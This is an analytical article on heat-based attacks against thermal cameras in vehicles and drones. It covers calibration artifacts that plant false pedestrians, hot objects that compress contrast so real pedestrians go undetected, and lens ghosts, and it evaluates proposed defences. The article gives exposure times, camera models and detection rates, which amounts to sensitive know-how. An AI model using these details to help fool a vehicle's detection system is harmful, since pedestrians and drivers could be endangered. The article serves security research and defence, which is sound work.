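A vehicle can also combine its thermal camera with an ordinary one, which the heat does not affect. The team tested two models that use both kinds of image, again with simulated shapes. One was a version of Faster R-CNN that takes the colour and thermal images as a single four-channel input. The other, DAMSDet, extracts features from each image separately and then selects the most useful ones for each object. Without an attack, both had an mAP@50 of at least 0.94 for pedestrians.

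The false pedestrian appeared only in the thermal image, yet the combined Faster R-CNN detected it in up to 69.7 percent of cases and DAMSDet in up to 56.4 percent. The colour image therefore helped, but not enough for the models to reject most of the false shapes. Both rates peaked when the shape was about 50 grey levels darker than the background and fell when it was darker still.

The DAMSDet figure is uncertain. The paper's appendix on rerunning the tests lists a success rate of 56 percent but later gives 43.6 percent as the expected result. Since 43.6 and 56.4 add up to 100, one of them is probably the failure rate. The paper doesn't make clear which, so the false pedestrian may have fooled DAMSDet in slightly less than half of the images.

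### Outdoor tests and driving

For the outdoor tests, the team mounted the cameras on a small wheeled robot and then on a car. The average scene temperature was 26 to 28 °C at night and 31 to 33 °C by day. The table gives the share of images in which the models reported the false pedestrian. For the moving tests, the paper gives the rate that all three models reached or exceeded:

| Camera | Night | Day | Robot, up to 10 km/h | Car, 40 km/h |
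|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2S | 100% | 100% | at least 94.6% | at least 91.8% |
| XK-C130 | 100% | 100% | at least 81% | at least 83.6% |
| Boson | 90% | 73% | at least 61% | at least 55.1% |

At night the T2S reached its full rate about 25 seconds after the calibration, the XK-C130 after 50 seconds and the Boson after about two minutes. A vehicle could therefore be well past the heat source before its camera showed a pedestrian.

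The Boson's lower rates are partly due to its lens, which focuses on distant objects. The team had to put the heater farther away to get a sharp outline. The resulting shape was smaller and needed more contrast.

Daylight made the attack harder on all three cameras. The Boson needed 83 seconds of exposure, compared with 60 at night, and the attack was still less effective. The other two needed more than twice as long as at night. The team attributes this to the warmer surfaces behind the shape. Equalization may also contribute, because a sunlit scene can span a wider range of values, leaving fewer grey levels for the shape.

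The driving results show that motion does not remove the shape, but they are weaker evidence of how often an attack would work. At 40 km/h, the 500-metre route takes 45 seconds, and every frame from one drive contains the same false shape against a changing background, so all of those frames test a single exposure. The paper doesn't report how many separate exposures or drives it covers, or how long after a calibration each drive began. On the Boson, the shape would have reached about 84 percent of its full darkness by the end of a drive that started immediately after the calibration, which could also have lowered the rate.

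None of these tests included a system that brakes or steers. A real pedestrian grows larger in the image as the car approaches, but the false one stays the same size and in the same place for the whole route, like somebody keeping a constant distance ahead of a car at 40 km/h. Software that tracks objects over time might reject such a pedestrian, or it might brake before doing so.

### Where the moving average falls short

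The paper's explanation amounts to delayed burn-in, since the camera updates its offsets only at the end of each cycle. This accounts for the dark shape and its disappearance at the next calibration, but not the gradual darkening.

The camera must have kept its offset estimate after the calibration rather than updating it with a running average of the scene. A running average would have returned to the background level once the heater was gone, and the shape would have faded. With a weight of 0.2 and one update a second, 11 percent of the error would have been left after 10 seconds and about 1 percent after 20, but the measured shape became darker over that time. The shape also remained after 45 seconds of driving, during which a running average would have replaced the heater with road and sky.

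The explanation could still hold if the camera calculates its new offsets at the calibration but introduces them gradually, moving a fifth of the way towards the new values each second. This would fit the curve exactly, and it would be a sensible design because a sudden change of offsets makes the video jump. But the paper doesn't show that any of the three cameras works this way, and its formula describes a different process, an average over new images.

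The shape is also fainter than averaging would predict. With the moving average, 30 seconds of exposure would put more than 99 percent of the heater's contrast into the T2S's offset map. Even a plain average over the two-minute cycle would include a quarter of it. The heater was about 200 degrees hotter than an ordinary room, so in either case the shape should have been black, but it was only about 21 percent darker than before. On the Boson, a 30-second exposure darkened the shape by 24 grey levels out of 255. Either these cameras strongly limit each correction, as Hogasten's patent suggests, or the shape contains only a small remnant of the heat.

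### Evidence of a shutter

The paper calls the cameras' correction shutterless and says that shutters are more common in static uses such as equipment monitoring. However, it also mentions audible clicks during calibration and refers elsewhere to the cameras' shutter assembly. A manual from another manufacturer, Hikmicro, says the click its cameras make during calibration is a shutter moving in front of the sensor.

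Documents from two of the manufacturers are consistent with this. Xingkai Tech's specification for its XK-C130 lists "automatic shutter correction". FLIR's datasheet (2021) covers Boson versions with and without a shutter. By default, a Boson with a shutter performs a flat-field correction every 300 seconds, or sooner if its temperature changes. The correction takes less than a second. A Boson without a shutter performs one only on command, and the user must first point the camera at a uniform surface.

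Both versions also use a scene-based method that FLIR calls Silent Shutterless NUC (non-uniformity correction), which runs continuously alongside the other correction. The periodic calibration in the experiments was therefore much more likely a shutter correction. The mixed terminology may have caused the confusion. Teledyne FLIR's *Boson Datasheet* (2025) lists both methods in one line, as flat-field corrections "with" the shutterless method.

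A Boson without a shutter could produce burn-in more directly. FLIR warns that if the user runs a flat-field correction while the camera views an uneven scene, that scene will be "burned in" to the correction map. A heater in view at that moment would leave a dark shape. But that shape would appear at full strength immediately, whereas the one the team saw developed over minutes.

The type of calibration the T2S performs is unclear. In the other two cameras, a closed shutter would have blocked the sensor's view of the heater while the camera measured its errors, so something else must have introduced the shape into the offset map.

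### After-images in heated pixels

According to FLIR's account in IFSEC Global's *Are thermal cameras damaged by solar radiation?*, when the Sun crosses the view of a fixed camera, the exposed pixels absorb so much energy that an image of the Sun remains after it has moved on. This after-image usually lasts a few minutes, fading with time and with each shutter correction. A FLIR camera manual, *Eastern or Western Exposure*, states that the longer the camera views the Sun, the longer it needs to recover.

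The patent *Burn-in Mitigation and Associated Imaging Systems and Methods* covers a way to remove the mark from microbolometers that faced the Sun while the array was switched off. A camera that is off cannot average a scene or update an offset map, so the mark does not come from image processing.

The dark shape on the Boson developed too slowly to be explained by the ordinary delay with which a microbolometer responds to a change in radiation. *VisionSIM* (2026), which describes a simulator for robot cameras, gives typical time constants of 5 to 15 milliseconds, and the value for the Boson is 8 milliseconds. A pixel with that time constant completes 99.9 percent of its response within 55 milliseconds, while the dark shape took about three thousand times as long to develop. A post in the forum thread *Did someone know what happen with this drone camera?* attributes after-images to heat that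 lingers in the pixels and the structures around them. That is plausible, but a forum post is weak evidence.

An after-image and a shutter correction could together produce the shape the team recorded. Suppose the ideal pixel A has just faced the heater and still reads 200 counts too high. When the shutter closes, A reads 1,700 counts instead of 1,500. The camera treats the extra 200 as sensor error and subtracts it from then on. When the shutter opens on a wall at 1,500 counts, A still reads 1,700, so the image shows the correct 1,500. But A keeps recovering while the stored correction stays at 200. With the Boson's time constant of 24.3 seconds, the leftover signal falls to 74 counts after 24 seconds, and the image shows 1,374. After two minutes it shows about 1,301.

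In general, if r is the leftover signal at the moment of calibration and τ the time constant of the recovery, the error after time t is

−r·(1 − e^(−t/τ))

This is the same curve as the moving average, with e^(−1/τ) in place of 1 − ω, so a good fit to the measurements cannot show whether the correction or the pixel is changing slowly. The after-image explanation also accounts for why the shape persisted during driving, disappeared at a later calibration and was only modestly strong, since a remnant of about 1 percent of the heater's signal could be enough.

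This explanation is an inference from the published measurements and the manuals. Neither Bhupathiraju and colleagues nor the manufacturers propose it for these experiments. One reason to doubt it is that the manuals describe after-images left by the Sun, which at a wavelength of 10 micrometres radiates about 55 times as strongly as a black surface at 240 °C. They contain no information on whether a much weaker source also leaves an after-image.

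The other difficulty is a test on the T2S in which the exposure ended 10 seconds before or after the calibration. The shape was still 18 percent darker than normal, compared with about 21 percent when the exposure ended at the calibration. If the pixels recovered with a time constant of 4.5 seconds, only 11 percent of the after-image would have remained after a 10-second gap, and the darkening should have been about 2 percent. An average that gives every moment of the cycle equal weight fits this result better. However, the paper reports a single figure for early and late exposures, and an after-image would easily explain the late ones. The T2S may also work differently from the other two cameras.

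### An experiment that would decide between them

The simplest test is to look at the pixel values before the camera corrects them. If the pixels recover slowly, these values will take seconds or minutes to fall back to normal in the heated area after the heater is gone, at the same rate as the shape darkens in the corrected image. If the correction is responsible, they will return to normal within a fraction of a second, and only the corrected image will keep changing.

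The Boson appears suitable for this test because its status data include separate on-off settings for the flat-field offsets and the scene-based method. A second test would be to switch off only the scene-based method. If the shape still appeared, that method could not be its cause. A third test needs no access to the settings. After an exposure without any calibration, an after-image should appear as a bright shape that fades.

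The answer matters for protection because the team's proposed countermeasure limits how far the offset can rise while the camera averages the scene, but would not prevent a shutter correction from storing an after-image.

### Limits of the experiments

The team used heaters 10 to 15 centimetres wide at distances of up to 5 metres. They expect larger hot surfaces, such as engine parts, to have a similar effect from farther away, but did not test this. The heater left a round patch around the human outline, and the researchers describe this pattern as simple and easy to identify. They did not optimise the shapes against any detection model. Optimised patterns might succeed more often or look less conspicuous, as they did in the attacks with patches and clothing, but those patterns did not have to pass through the camera's correction.

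The paper also lists sunlight, vehicle tailpipes and motorcycle exhausts as natural sources that could cause calibration artifacts. After-images of the Sun show that similar effects occur without an attacker. But a natural source would leave its own outline, and the experiments don't show how often a detection model would mistake a patch shaped like the Sun or an exhaust pipe for a pedestrian.

The researchers published their images, models and scripts. Anyone can use these to check the detection rates, but finding out whether and why another camera of the same type would produce the shape requires new exposures. No other group appears to have published any.

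Before publication, the team reported its findings to the makers of the tested cameras, but it had not received replies when it finished the paper. In March, University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026) reported that Sara Rampazzi, who leads the research group, did not expect to hear from the companies because they tend to keep their processing methods secret. None appears to have responded publicly since. A manufacturer could quickly settle what the mechanism is, since it knows what its camera does during calibration.

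## How sensor-level attacks differ from scene-level attacks

A cold patch on a wall and a calibration artifact can give an object detector the same dark shape, so a single image may not be enough to tell them apart. They differ in which value in the camera's calculation is wrong, which determines what happens to the shape when the camera turns, the heat source leaves or somebody walks past.

### The line in the pixel model

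A pixel reports y = g·x + o. The camera applies its stored gain G and offset O to get the corrected value z:

z = G·(g·x + o) + O

If the stored values match the pixel, z equals x. A scene-level attack changes the incoming radiation by some amount Δx. The stored values still match, so z = x + Δx, and the camera correctly shows the altered radiation.

A sensor-level attack on the correction makes the camera's estimates of g and o wrong, and G and O with them. If only the offset is wrong, by ΔO, then

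z = x + ΔO

An error ΔG in the stored gain would add ΔG·y, which grows with the pixel's output y. Most cameras recalculate only the offset during use, so the offset error ΔO matters more.

The two results look alike, but Δx belongs to a place in the scene and ΔO belongs to a pixel. Ness, Oved and Kakon (2017), in *Derivative Based Focal Plane Array Nonuniformity Correction*, used this difference to measure fixed-pattern noise. If the array moves sideways by one pixel, each pixel receives the radiation that its neighbour received before, but keeps its own offset. Comparing the frames separates the scene from the sensor's pattern. To get the same effect in their experiment, they turned a whole microbolometer camera at a steady rate.

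This definition covers both possible causes of a calibration artifact: averaging of the heat source and slow recovery of the heated pixels. Either way, the stored value no longer matches the pixel.

### A camera that pans by 50 pixels

Suppose two identical cameras each face a wall that delivers 1,500 counts. On the first wall there is a cold patch, so the pixels around column 300 receive only 1,300 counts. The second wall is bare, but the second camera's offset map subtracts 200 counts too many around column 300. Both cameras then turn to the right until the scene has moved 50 pixels to the left. Their images show:

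| | Column 250 | Column 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, before the turn | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| Patch, after the turn | 1,300 | 1,500 |
| Calibration artifact, before the turn | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| Calibration artifact, after the turn | 1,500 | 1,300 |

When the camera turns, the patch moves 50 pixels across the image while the artifact stays at column 300. If the camera spreads a 50-degree view over 640 pixels, it turned about 4 degrees. A real person 10 metres away would have had to step about 70 centimetres to the side, at exactly the right speed, to stay at column 300.

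The comparison works only when the camera moves. Even then, a pattern that stays in the same place in the frame doesn't prove that the correction is at fault, because a mark on the lens would stay in place too. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) discusses printed stickers that earlier researchers had put on the lenses of ordinary cameras. Such a sticker adds the same pattern to every frame. In the pixel model it changes x, because it alters the light before it reaches the sensor, but the pattern still moves with the camera.

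He and colleagues scratched lenses and lens covers. A scratch turns a bright light into a streak that follows the light across the image. In simulation, the streaks made vehicles seem up to 32 percent closer or 36 percent farther away. The researchers tested only visible-light cameras.

### People who pass behind the shape

The camera adds ΔO to whatever the pixel receives. Suppose a pedestrian who delivers 1,700 counts walks along the second wall, which delivers 1,500. Where the artifact covers the pedestrian, the image also shows 1,500, so that part of the body blends into the bare wall. A false pedestrian could therefore hide part of a real one. A patch on the wall cannot do this, because a person in front of the patch blocks its radiation. Bhupathiraju and colleagues counted how often models detected the false pedestrian, but not how often the models missed a real one it covered.

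The artifact would remain even with the lens covered. In one of the burn-in tests by Li and colleagues, a hand blocked the view and the imprint of the scene appeared over the hand in the image.

Each thermal camera has its own offset map, so a second one beside the first would record a thermal patch but not a calibration artifact, unless it had also recalibrated around the time it faced the heat source. An ordinary camera is less useful for telling the two apart, because neither has to look like a person in visible light.

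He and colleagues distinguish attacks that stay at one location, which affect every passing vehicle, from attacks that stay with one vehicle. Calibration artifacts have features of both, because the heat source stays in one place but the error travels only with vehicles whose cameras recalibrated at the wrong time.

### The two kinds of attack compared

| | Scene-level attack | Attack on the correction |
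|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Incoming radiation x | Stored gain G or offset O |
| Attacker's knowledge | The detection model or its outputs | How and when the camera recalibrates |
| Control over shape | Optimised patterns, but only coarse ones | Outline of the heat source; so far simple human figures |
| Duration | While the pattern is in view | After the exposure, until a later update |
| Movement in the image | Moves with the object that carries it | None |
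| Cameras affected | Every thermal camera that views the pattern | Only cameras that stored the error |
| Traces | The patch or garment itself | Earlier video of the heat source; the offset map until the next update |

The two kinds of attack differ in degree in how much the attacker must know. Hu and colleagues optimised their cold pattern without using the detection models' internals, but they still needed the models' outputs. Bhupathiraju and colleagues needed neither, because they used plain human outlines. An attacker who wanted optimised shapes would need to know about the model as well as the camera.

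Chen and colleagues point out that fine patterns on patches blur at long range, but a calibration artifact covers the same number of pixels wherever the vehicle goes, so it never becomes too small to detect.

An investigator can find a patch later if it is still there. After an attack on the correction, the heat source may be gone, and the camera overwrites the faulty offsets at its next successful update. The best remaining evidence is probably the camera's video, which should show a bright object and later a dark shape with the same outline at the same pixels. Measuring the error exactly would require the offset map or the uncorrected pixel values from that time.

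### Hot objects that compress the contrast

Two other effects that Bhupathiraju and colleagues studied are harder to place, because they exploit the camera without changing its estimate of the fixed pattern. One occurs during equalization. If the camera stretches the range of counts evenly, a pixel with I counts gets the grey level

α · 255 · (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

where I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest values in the image and α is a scaling factor. For the T2S camera, 0.83 fitted the measurements best. The example below uses α = 1 for simplicity.

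Suppose the coldest pixel has 6,800 counts, the hottest has 7,500 and a pedestrian has 7,250. The pedestrian's grey level is 255 × 450 / 700, or 164. If an object with 9,500 counts comes into view, the range grows from 700 to 2,700 counts. The pedestrian still has 7,250 counts in the raw image, but the pedestrian's grey level falls to 42. A road surface at 7,000 counts falls from grey level 73 to 19, so the difference between pedestrian and road shrinks from 91 grey levels to 24.

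The team's hottest source reduced a pedestrian's pixel values on the T2S by 91 percent from 2 metres away and by 50 percent from 20 metres. The pedestrian's own position made no difference, because the camera applied one mapping to the whole image.

The team then added recorded heat sources to FLIR's street images and stretched the results evenly. With a source at 150 °C, the mAP@50 for pedestrians fell below 0.1 for all three thermal models. Compared with their normal scores, that is a loss of at least 71 percent for YOLOv5, 67 percent for YOLOv8 and 86 percent for Faster R-CNN, although the paper's abstract gives the loss as 50 percent. Cars were somewhat easier to detect. With a source at 240 °C, the scores for cars fell below 0.1 for YOLOv5, 0.15 for Faster R-CNN and 0.25 for YOLOv8.

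Adding a colour image helped DAMSDet far more than Faster R-CNN on pedestrians, where DAMSDet lost 0.31 and the combined Faster R-CNN lost 0.80. The losses on cars were smaller, at 0.18 for DAMSDet and 0.10 for Faster R-CNN.

All these scores assume an even stretch, but the cameras mostly use plateau equalization, a form of histogram equalization that limits the influence of the most common values. Bhupathiraju and colleagues argue that this method becomes an even stretch when no value in the image is common enough to reach the limit. By their count, 19 percent of FLIR's images meet this condition at a limit of 2,500, and 32 percent do at 3,500. Even if they are right, most street images would not meet it without a heat source.

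The argument is doubtful because, in the usual form of plateau equalization, an image that never reaches the limit gets ordinary histogram equalization, which is not an even stretch. This doesn't affect the measured loss of contrast, but it makes the estimates of how often the effect would occur on the road unreliable.

The team also simulated two other forms of histogram equalization. The ranges cover the three models:

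| Method | Pedestrians missed | Cars missed |
|---|---|---|
| CLAHE, which equalizes each region of the image separately | 66–81% | 31–46% |
| BBHE, which equalizes values above and below the mean separately | 72–87% | 51–65% |

With CLAHE, a hot object affects mainly its own region of the image. The paper does not report miss rates for these tests without the heat source. Both YOLO models scored 0.35 or less for pedestrians on normal images, so they probably would have missed many of these people without it.

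The outdoor tests have a better baseline, since all three models detected a crossing pedestrian at least 96 percent of the time at night without the heater. With the heater on, they missed the pedestrian in every image from the T2S and the Boson, and the results by day were the same. On the XK-C130, Faster R-CNN still found the pedestrian in up to 46 percent of the night images.

In a night test with cameras in a car travelling at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian, the models missed the person in all of the Boson's images and in 43 to 78 percent of the XK-C130's. For the T2S, the paper reports miss rates of 93 percent for Faster R-CNN and 100 percent for the YOLO models, but the team's conference slides show 73 percent for that camera. The team had deliberately set a high plateau limit on the Boson to produce the effect, so its 100 percent miss rate does not represent a camera with ordinary settings.

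In the pixel model, the heater changes x only at the pixels it covers. It degrades the rest of the image through a mapping that all pixels share. The camera recalculates this mapping as the scene changes, so the pedestrian's contrast returns once the heater is gone.

### Reflections inside the lens

The other effect is the lens ghost. Some radiation from a hot object reflects between the lens surfaces and lands on the opposite side of the image. If the source is at (x_s, y_s) and the optical centre at (x_o, y_o), the ghost appears at

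(2x_o − x_s, 2y_o − y_s)

With the optical centre at column 320, a source at column 420 produces a ghost at column 220. If the camera pans as in the earlier example, the source moves to column 370 and the ghost to column 270. The ghost moves 50 pixels to the right, while the patch and the rest of the scene move 50 pixels to the left.

In ordinary cameras, ghosts usually take the shape of the lens aperture. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that ghosts in the Boson instead keep the outline of the source, but upside down. They attribute this to the round apertures and special lens materials of thermal cameras. The effect depends strongly on the camera, and according to their slides, the ghosts in the T2S and XK-C130 were too faint to cause a detection.

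In simulated images, human-shaped ghosts could make the models report a pedestrian. The highest success rate was at least 99.7 percent for each of the three thermal models, 98.0 percent for DAMSDet and 91.1 percent for the combined Faster R-CNN. These rates are much higher than those for calibration artifacts, probably because the ghosts are bright, as pedestrians usually are at night.

Outdoors, with the Boson standing still, Faster R-CNN reported a pedestrian in every image. At night, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 also did so at 2 metres from the source, but at 1 metre, where the ghost was larger, their rates fell to 76 and 61 percent. Motion reduced the effect much more. When a robot drove towards the source at 2.5 km/h, the rates were 76 percent for Faster R-CNN, 28 percent for YOLOv5 and 24 percent for YOLOv8. The researchers note that someone would have to keep adjusting the source to maintain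 the right reflection. A calibration artifact needs no such adjustment, even at 40 km/h.

A ghost changes x because the reflected radiation reaches the pixels. It does not change G or O, and it disappears when its source does. A hotter source makes a brighter ghost, but it also widens the range of values in the image, which can make the ghost fainter after equalization.

### How the disturbance enters and where the error stays

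An attack on the calibration differs from a scene-level attack even when it uses a heater in front of the camera, because its effect outlasts the change to the scene. During the exposure, the heater changes x, and the camera shows it as the hot object it is. Once the heater is gone, the scene is normal again and the false shape exists only in the camera.

The objection therefore concerns the means of delivery, while the pixel model concerns the place where the error is stored:

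| Effect | How it enters the camera | What remains after the source has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Patch or clothing | Radiation from the scene | Nothing |
| Compressed contrast | Radiation from the scene | Nothing, once the camera recalculates the mapping |
| Lens ghost | Radiation reflected in the lens | Nothing |
| Calibration artifact | Radiation from the scene | An error in the offset map |
| Electromagnetic interference | Wiring | Nothing, unless the correction learns the stripes |

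"Nothing" assumes that the effect was too brief to burn in.

Older definitions in sensor security mostly classify attacks by how they are delivered. *Sensor Security* (2022) covers attacks that put a false signal directly into the sensing element and excludes those that change the quantity being measured, such as the air pressure in a room. A heater changes the radiation that a thermal camera is built to measure, so by this rule, using one to attack the camera's calibration is a scene-level attack, like using patches or clothing.

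*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) gives another definition, citing Fu and Xu's term "transduction attacks" for attacks that exploit a weakness in a sensor's physics to falsify its output. Whether this includes calibration artifacts depends on what causes them, which is still uncertain. It would include them if they come from heated pixels that recover slowly, but the term fits poorly if they come from averaging the scene, because the weakness is then in a calculation.

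### Where other researchers draw the line

Sara Rampazzi, who leads the group behind the heat experiments, uses a broader category. According to the University of Florida, she describes all three effects as internal to the sensor because the data is already altered when the drone or car receives it. This grouping is useful to a developer who gets only the finished 8-bit image and cannot change the camera's processing. But it puts a ghost that disappears when its source does in the same group as an error that lasts for minutes.

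*Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, October 2026), a survey of thermal attacks on vehicles, makes nearly the same distinction. Only three of its thirteen works concern thermal cameras. The others cover attacks that infer what a computer is doing, or copy its models, mostly from its temperature, power use or clock speed. The survey divides the three camera works into attacks on the camera's "pipeline", meaning equalization, calibration and the lens, and attacks on the scene. *The Heat is On* is the only pipeline example. The scene examples are the bulb board and HOTCOLD Block, the design with warming and cooling pastes.

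Aaryan and Zhou say all three works involve the same kind of attacker, someone who can place or wear heat sources near the camera but cannot change its software or the detection model. This answers the objection about delivery in a similar way, since one kind of attacker can cause two kinds of failure. They conclude that patches require less knowledge of the camera but more control of the scene. They expect the remedy for pipeline attacks to be changes to the camera's processing, and the remedy for scene attacks to be models that withstand plausible heat patterns.

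Some details in Aaryan and Zhou's survey are less reliable. They give the timescale of *The Heat is On* as frames to seconds. That fits equalization and ghosts, but calibration artifacts can take minutes to develop fully. They also say the bulb board works without knowledge of the detection model and transfers to other models, but Zhu and colleagues designed it against their own fine-tuned model, and the pattern transferred poorly to Cascade R-CNN. Aaryan and Zhou did no experiments with infrared cameras, so their survey does not independently confirm any of the three effects.

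*The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) sorts 48 studies of attacks on self-driving vehicles by stage: the sensor's input, the processing, and the early or late combination of several sensors. A calibration artifact would be hard to place in this scheme because it enters as input and persists in the processing.

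## 2026: defences in the correction step and beyond it

The most direct defence against a calibration artifact is to keep the error out of the offset map. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose doing this with a rule they call attack-aware calibration, which stops updating a pixel when its estimate has been rising for too long. The older gates against burn-in also stopped updates, but they did so when the scene was still.

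### Pausing updates after a long rise

With scene-based correction, passing traffic moves a pixel's average up and down, but a heat source that stays in view pushes it up frame after frame. The rule therefore gives every pixel a counter. With each new frame, the camera

- compares the pixel's averaged offset with the value from the previous frame;
- adds one to the counter if the average has risen, or resets the counter to zero if it has fallen;
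- stops updating the pixel's offset once the counter passes a threshold;
- resumes the updates when the average falls, which suggests that the heat source has gone.

"Offset" here means the amount the camera subtracts, so a hot object raises it. The camera has to keep calculating the average during a pause, or it would never detect the fall. All other pixels continue as usual.

The rule limits the error but doesn't prevent it, because the offset keeps rising until the counter reaches the threshold. If the Boson averages the scene as the paper's formula implies, with a time constant of 24.3 seconds, the offset would reach 34 percent of the heat source's contrast before a pause at 10 seconds, compared with 71 percent after an uninterrupted exposure of 30 seconds, so the false shape would be about half as dark. On the T2S, with a time constant of 4.5 seconds, the offset would reach 67 percent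 within 5 seconds, so that camera needs a much lower threshold.

### The tests and the frame counts

Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested the rule on one recorded exposure. The Boson had faced the heater for 30 seconds before a calibration, which left a shape 24 grey levels darker than normal. They ran the algorithm on the recorded frames with a threshold of 600 and report that the shape disappeared. In their conference slides they call this a 100 percent success rate, but in the paper they describe no other exposure and don't state how much darkening remained. They also report that the heater was too close to the lens for the Boson to focus on it, so the test probably involved a blurred shape rather than a sharp human outline.

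In the other test, a pedestrian stood 5 metres from the camera for five minutes. The rule paused the updates for only 3.6 seconds in total, because slight body movements kept lowering the average. Faster R-CNN detected the person with a confidence of 92 percent. The paper does not report the confidence without the rule.

This test shows that the rule rarely mistakes a standing person for an attack. With a time constant of 24.3 seconds, however, a scene-based correction would have absorbed nearly all of the person's contrast within two minutes, even with a pause of 3.6 seconds. Something else must have kept the person visible. The paper doesn't say whether the camera recalibrated during the five minutes, so the new offsets may never have taken effect.

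The thresholds come from a calculation that is wrong for the Boson. According to the paper, 5 seconds of exposure are enough to create a false pedestrian, or 125 frames on the T2S and 600 on the Boson. The T2S figure implies 25 frames a second, which is plausible. But the Boson figure implies 120, and Teledyne FLIR gives the camera's standard rate as 60, with 30 as an option. FLIR's datasheet for the newer Boson+ also gives a maximum of 60. At that rate, 5 seconds of exposure produce 300 frames, and 600 frames take 10 seconds.

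The 5-second exposure was also for the T2S, while the Boson needed 60 seconds in the outdoor test at night. A 10-second threshold is still well below that, so the mistake doesn't make the rule useless on the Boson. But it does affect how to interpret the test, because the caption of the picture showing the result gives the exposure as 10 seconds, not 30. If that is right and the camera ran at 60 frames a second, the counter reached its threshold only as the exposure ended, so the rule could hardly have made a difference.

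A threshold in seconds would avoid such confusion. Lenhard and colleagues note that thermal cameras under export restrictions often run below 9 frames a second. At 9 frames a second, a threshold of 600 frames would take 67 seconds to reach.

Nobody has tested the rule against an adversary who knows it. This may matter because small fluctuations reset the counter, as in the pedestrian test, so a good result with a steady heater may not hold for a less steady source. The team also ran the algorithm on recordings, not inside a camera. The rule would not stop a shutter correction from storing an after-image either.

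### Refusing bad updates and following real drift

A camera's offsets also keep rising while it warms up. If the rule pauses updates then, it blocks the correction the camera needs. Whether it pauses them depends on how fast the offsets drift compared with the random noise.

Suppose pixel B drifts upward by 15 counts in five minutes, and random noise changes each reading by about 2 counts. The running average lags behind the drift by the drift rate times the time constant, or 0.05 counts per second × 24.3 seconds = 1.2 counts. About one reading in four then falls below the average and resets the counter, so the count never comes near 600. If the pixel drifts 15 counts in one minute instead, the lag is 6 counts, or three times the noise. A reset then happens about once in 850 frames, and runs of 600 frames without a reset become common. The camera would stop correcting pixel B, and the error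 would grow by 15 counts with each further minute of drift.

A higher threshold makes such mistakes rarer but lets in more of the heat source. The paper says the rule preserves the correction of genuine drift, but it reports no test with a camera that is warming up. The rule also reacts only to rising offsets. An object colder than its surroundings lowers the offset and can burn in as a bright shape, so a complete version would have to count falls as well as rises.

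### Equalization and lens ghosts

The same team proposes two further fixes. For equalization, the software finds the sharp spikes that a hot source causes in the histogram (the count of pixels at each brightness level) and excludes them when calculating the mapping to grey levels. With a heater beside a standing pedestrian, Faster R-CNN then detected the person in 96.3 percent of images at 20 metres, 98.1 percent at 15 metres and all images at 10 and 5 metres. On 565 street images with harmless heat sources such as sunlight, the output stayed close to that of normal equalization, with a similarity score of 0.96 out of 1. For lens ghosts, the software finds pixels above about 9,500 counts, equivalent to a source at 80 °C, and darkens the opposite side of the image, where the reflection would appear. This removed every ghost in the test. People produce only 7,000 to 7,500 counts and do not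 trigger it, but the team didn't test the effect on a real pedestrian standing exactly opposite a hot exhaust. A lens hood would also reduce reflections but narrow the field of view.

The fixes affect each other. For example, restoring the contrast that a hot source removes also makes lens ghosts easier to detect. Bhupathiraju and colleagues warn in their slides that fixing one weakness alone strengthens another. They recommend using all three fixes together, but the paper tests each one separately.

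### What other measures could detect

Apart from the pause rule, the measures below are mostly proposals, or methods that engineers developed for other purposes.

| Measure | What it could detect or prevent | Test on calibration artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing updates after a long rise | Build-up during a steady exposure | One recorded exposure |
| Limiting the size of offset changes | Large errors from any cause | None |
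| Looking at the closed shutter again | Errors already in the offset map | None |
| Checking how detected objects move | Shapes that stay in the same pixels | None |
| Comparing different sensors | Objects that only one sensor detects | Only inside fusion models, with poor results |
| Shielding | Interference in the wiring, not heat | Not applicable |
| Training on faulty images | Shapes that the model has learned to reject | None |

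A limit on the size of the offset would be the simplest addition to the correction. Bhupathiraju and colleagues describe their own rule this way in their slides, but the paper describes a limit on the number of rising frames. Unlike the frame limit, a size limit does not depend on an unbroken rise, and it would also restrict an error that enters during a shutter correction.

In an ordinary street scene, a limit of 30 counts would still let the camera correct pixel B's drift, while keeping a false shape to 8 grey levels, far below the 40 that misled the detection models. In the foggy scene, which spans only 200 counts, the same limit would allow a false shape of 38 grey levels. Small changes can also add up over several updates, so the camera would have to measure the total change from a fixed reference, such as the factory offsets for its current temperature.

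### Looking at the shutter again

Any shape in a corrected frame taken with the shutter closed must come from the camera. If the offset map subtracts 200 counts too many in a human-shaped area, that area reads 1,300 counts while the rest of the frame reads 1,500. Checking for such shapes works whatever caused the error and requires no information about the scene.

If the cause is an after-image, the error shows only as the heated pixels recover, so the timing of a check matters. If those pixels read 200 counts too high during the correction, a shutter frame taken immediately afterwards would look normal. With the Boson's time constant, a frame taken one minute later would show the area 183 counts too cold. A new flat-field correction at that point would reveal the error and remove most of it.

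A flat-field correction interrupts a thermal camera's video while the camera views its shutter. *Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight* (Stone, Petersen and Peterson, 2026) describes a drone that uses a Boson+ camera, motion sensors and a laser range finder to work out its own position at speeds of up to 30 metres a second. Each interruption lasts 250 milliseconds to 1 second, so the drone can travel up to 30 metres without new images while errors in its estimated position build up.

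Stone and colleagues therefore have the drone's computer control when the shutter closes. The camera signals the computer when its internal measurements indicate that a correction is due. If the drone is flying slower than 5 metres a second and turning slower than 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) a second, the correction starts at once. Otherwise the computer postpones it until the drone slows down, for two minutes at most. The computer also runs a correction before every take-off. The delay probably doesn't harm image quality in mild conditions, since Orżanowski's array went much longer without a new correction in the laboratory. However, Stone and colleagues report that some artifacts remain after a correction, especially in the cold.

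This schedule suits navigation, but using it in a car could make the camera more vulnerable to heat. A car at 40 km/h covers 11 metres a second, so the computer would postpone corrections on the open road and tend to run them in stationary traffic, where a hot object can stay on the same pixels. A schedule designed for security would need another condition, for example that no very hot object has recently covered the same pixels for long. The camera could check this from its recent frames. Stone and colleagues had no reason to include such a condition, because they did not design the system to resist attacks.

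### Recalibrating from trusted sensors

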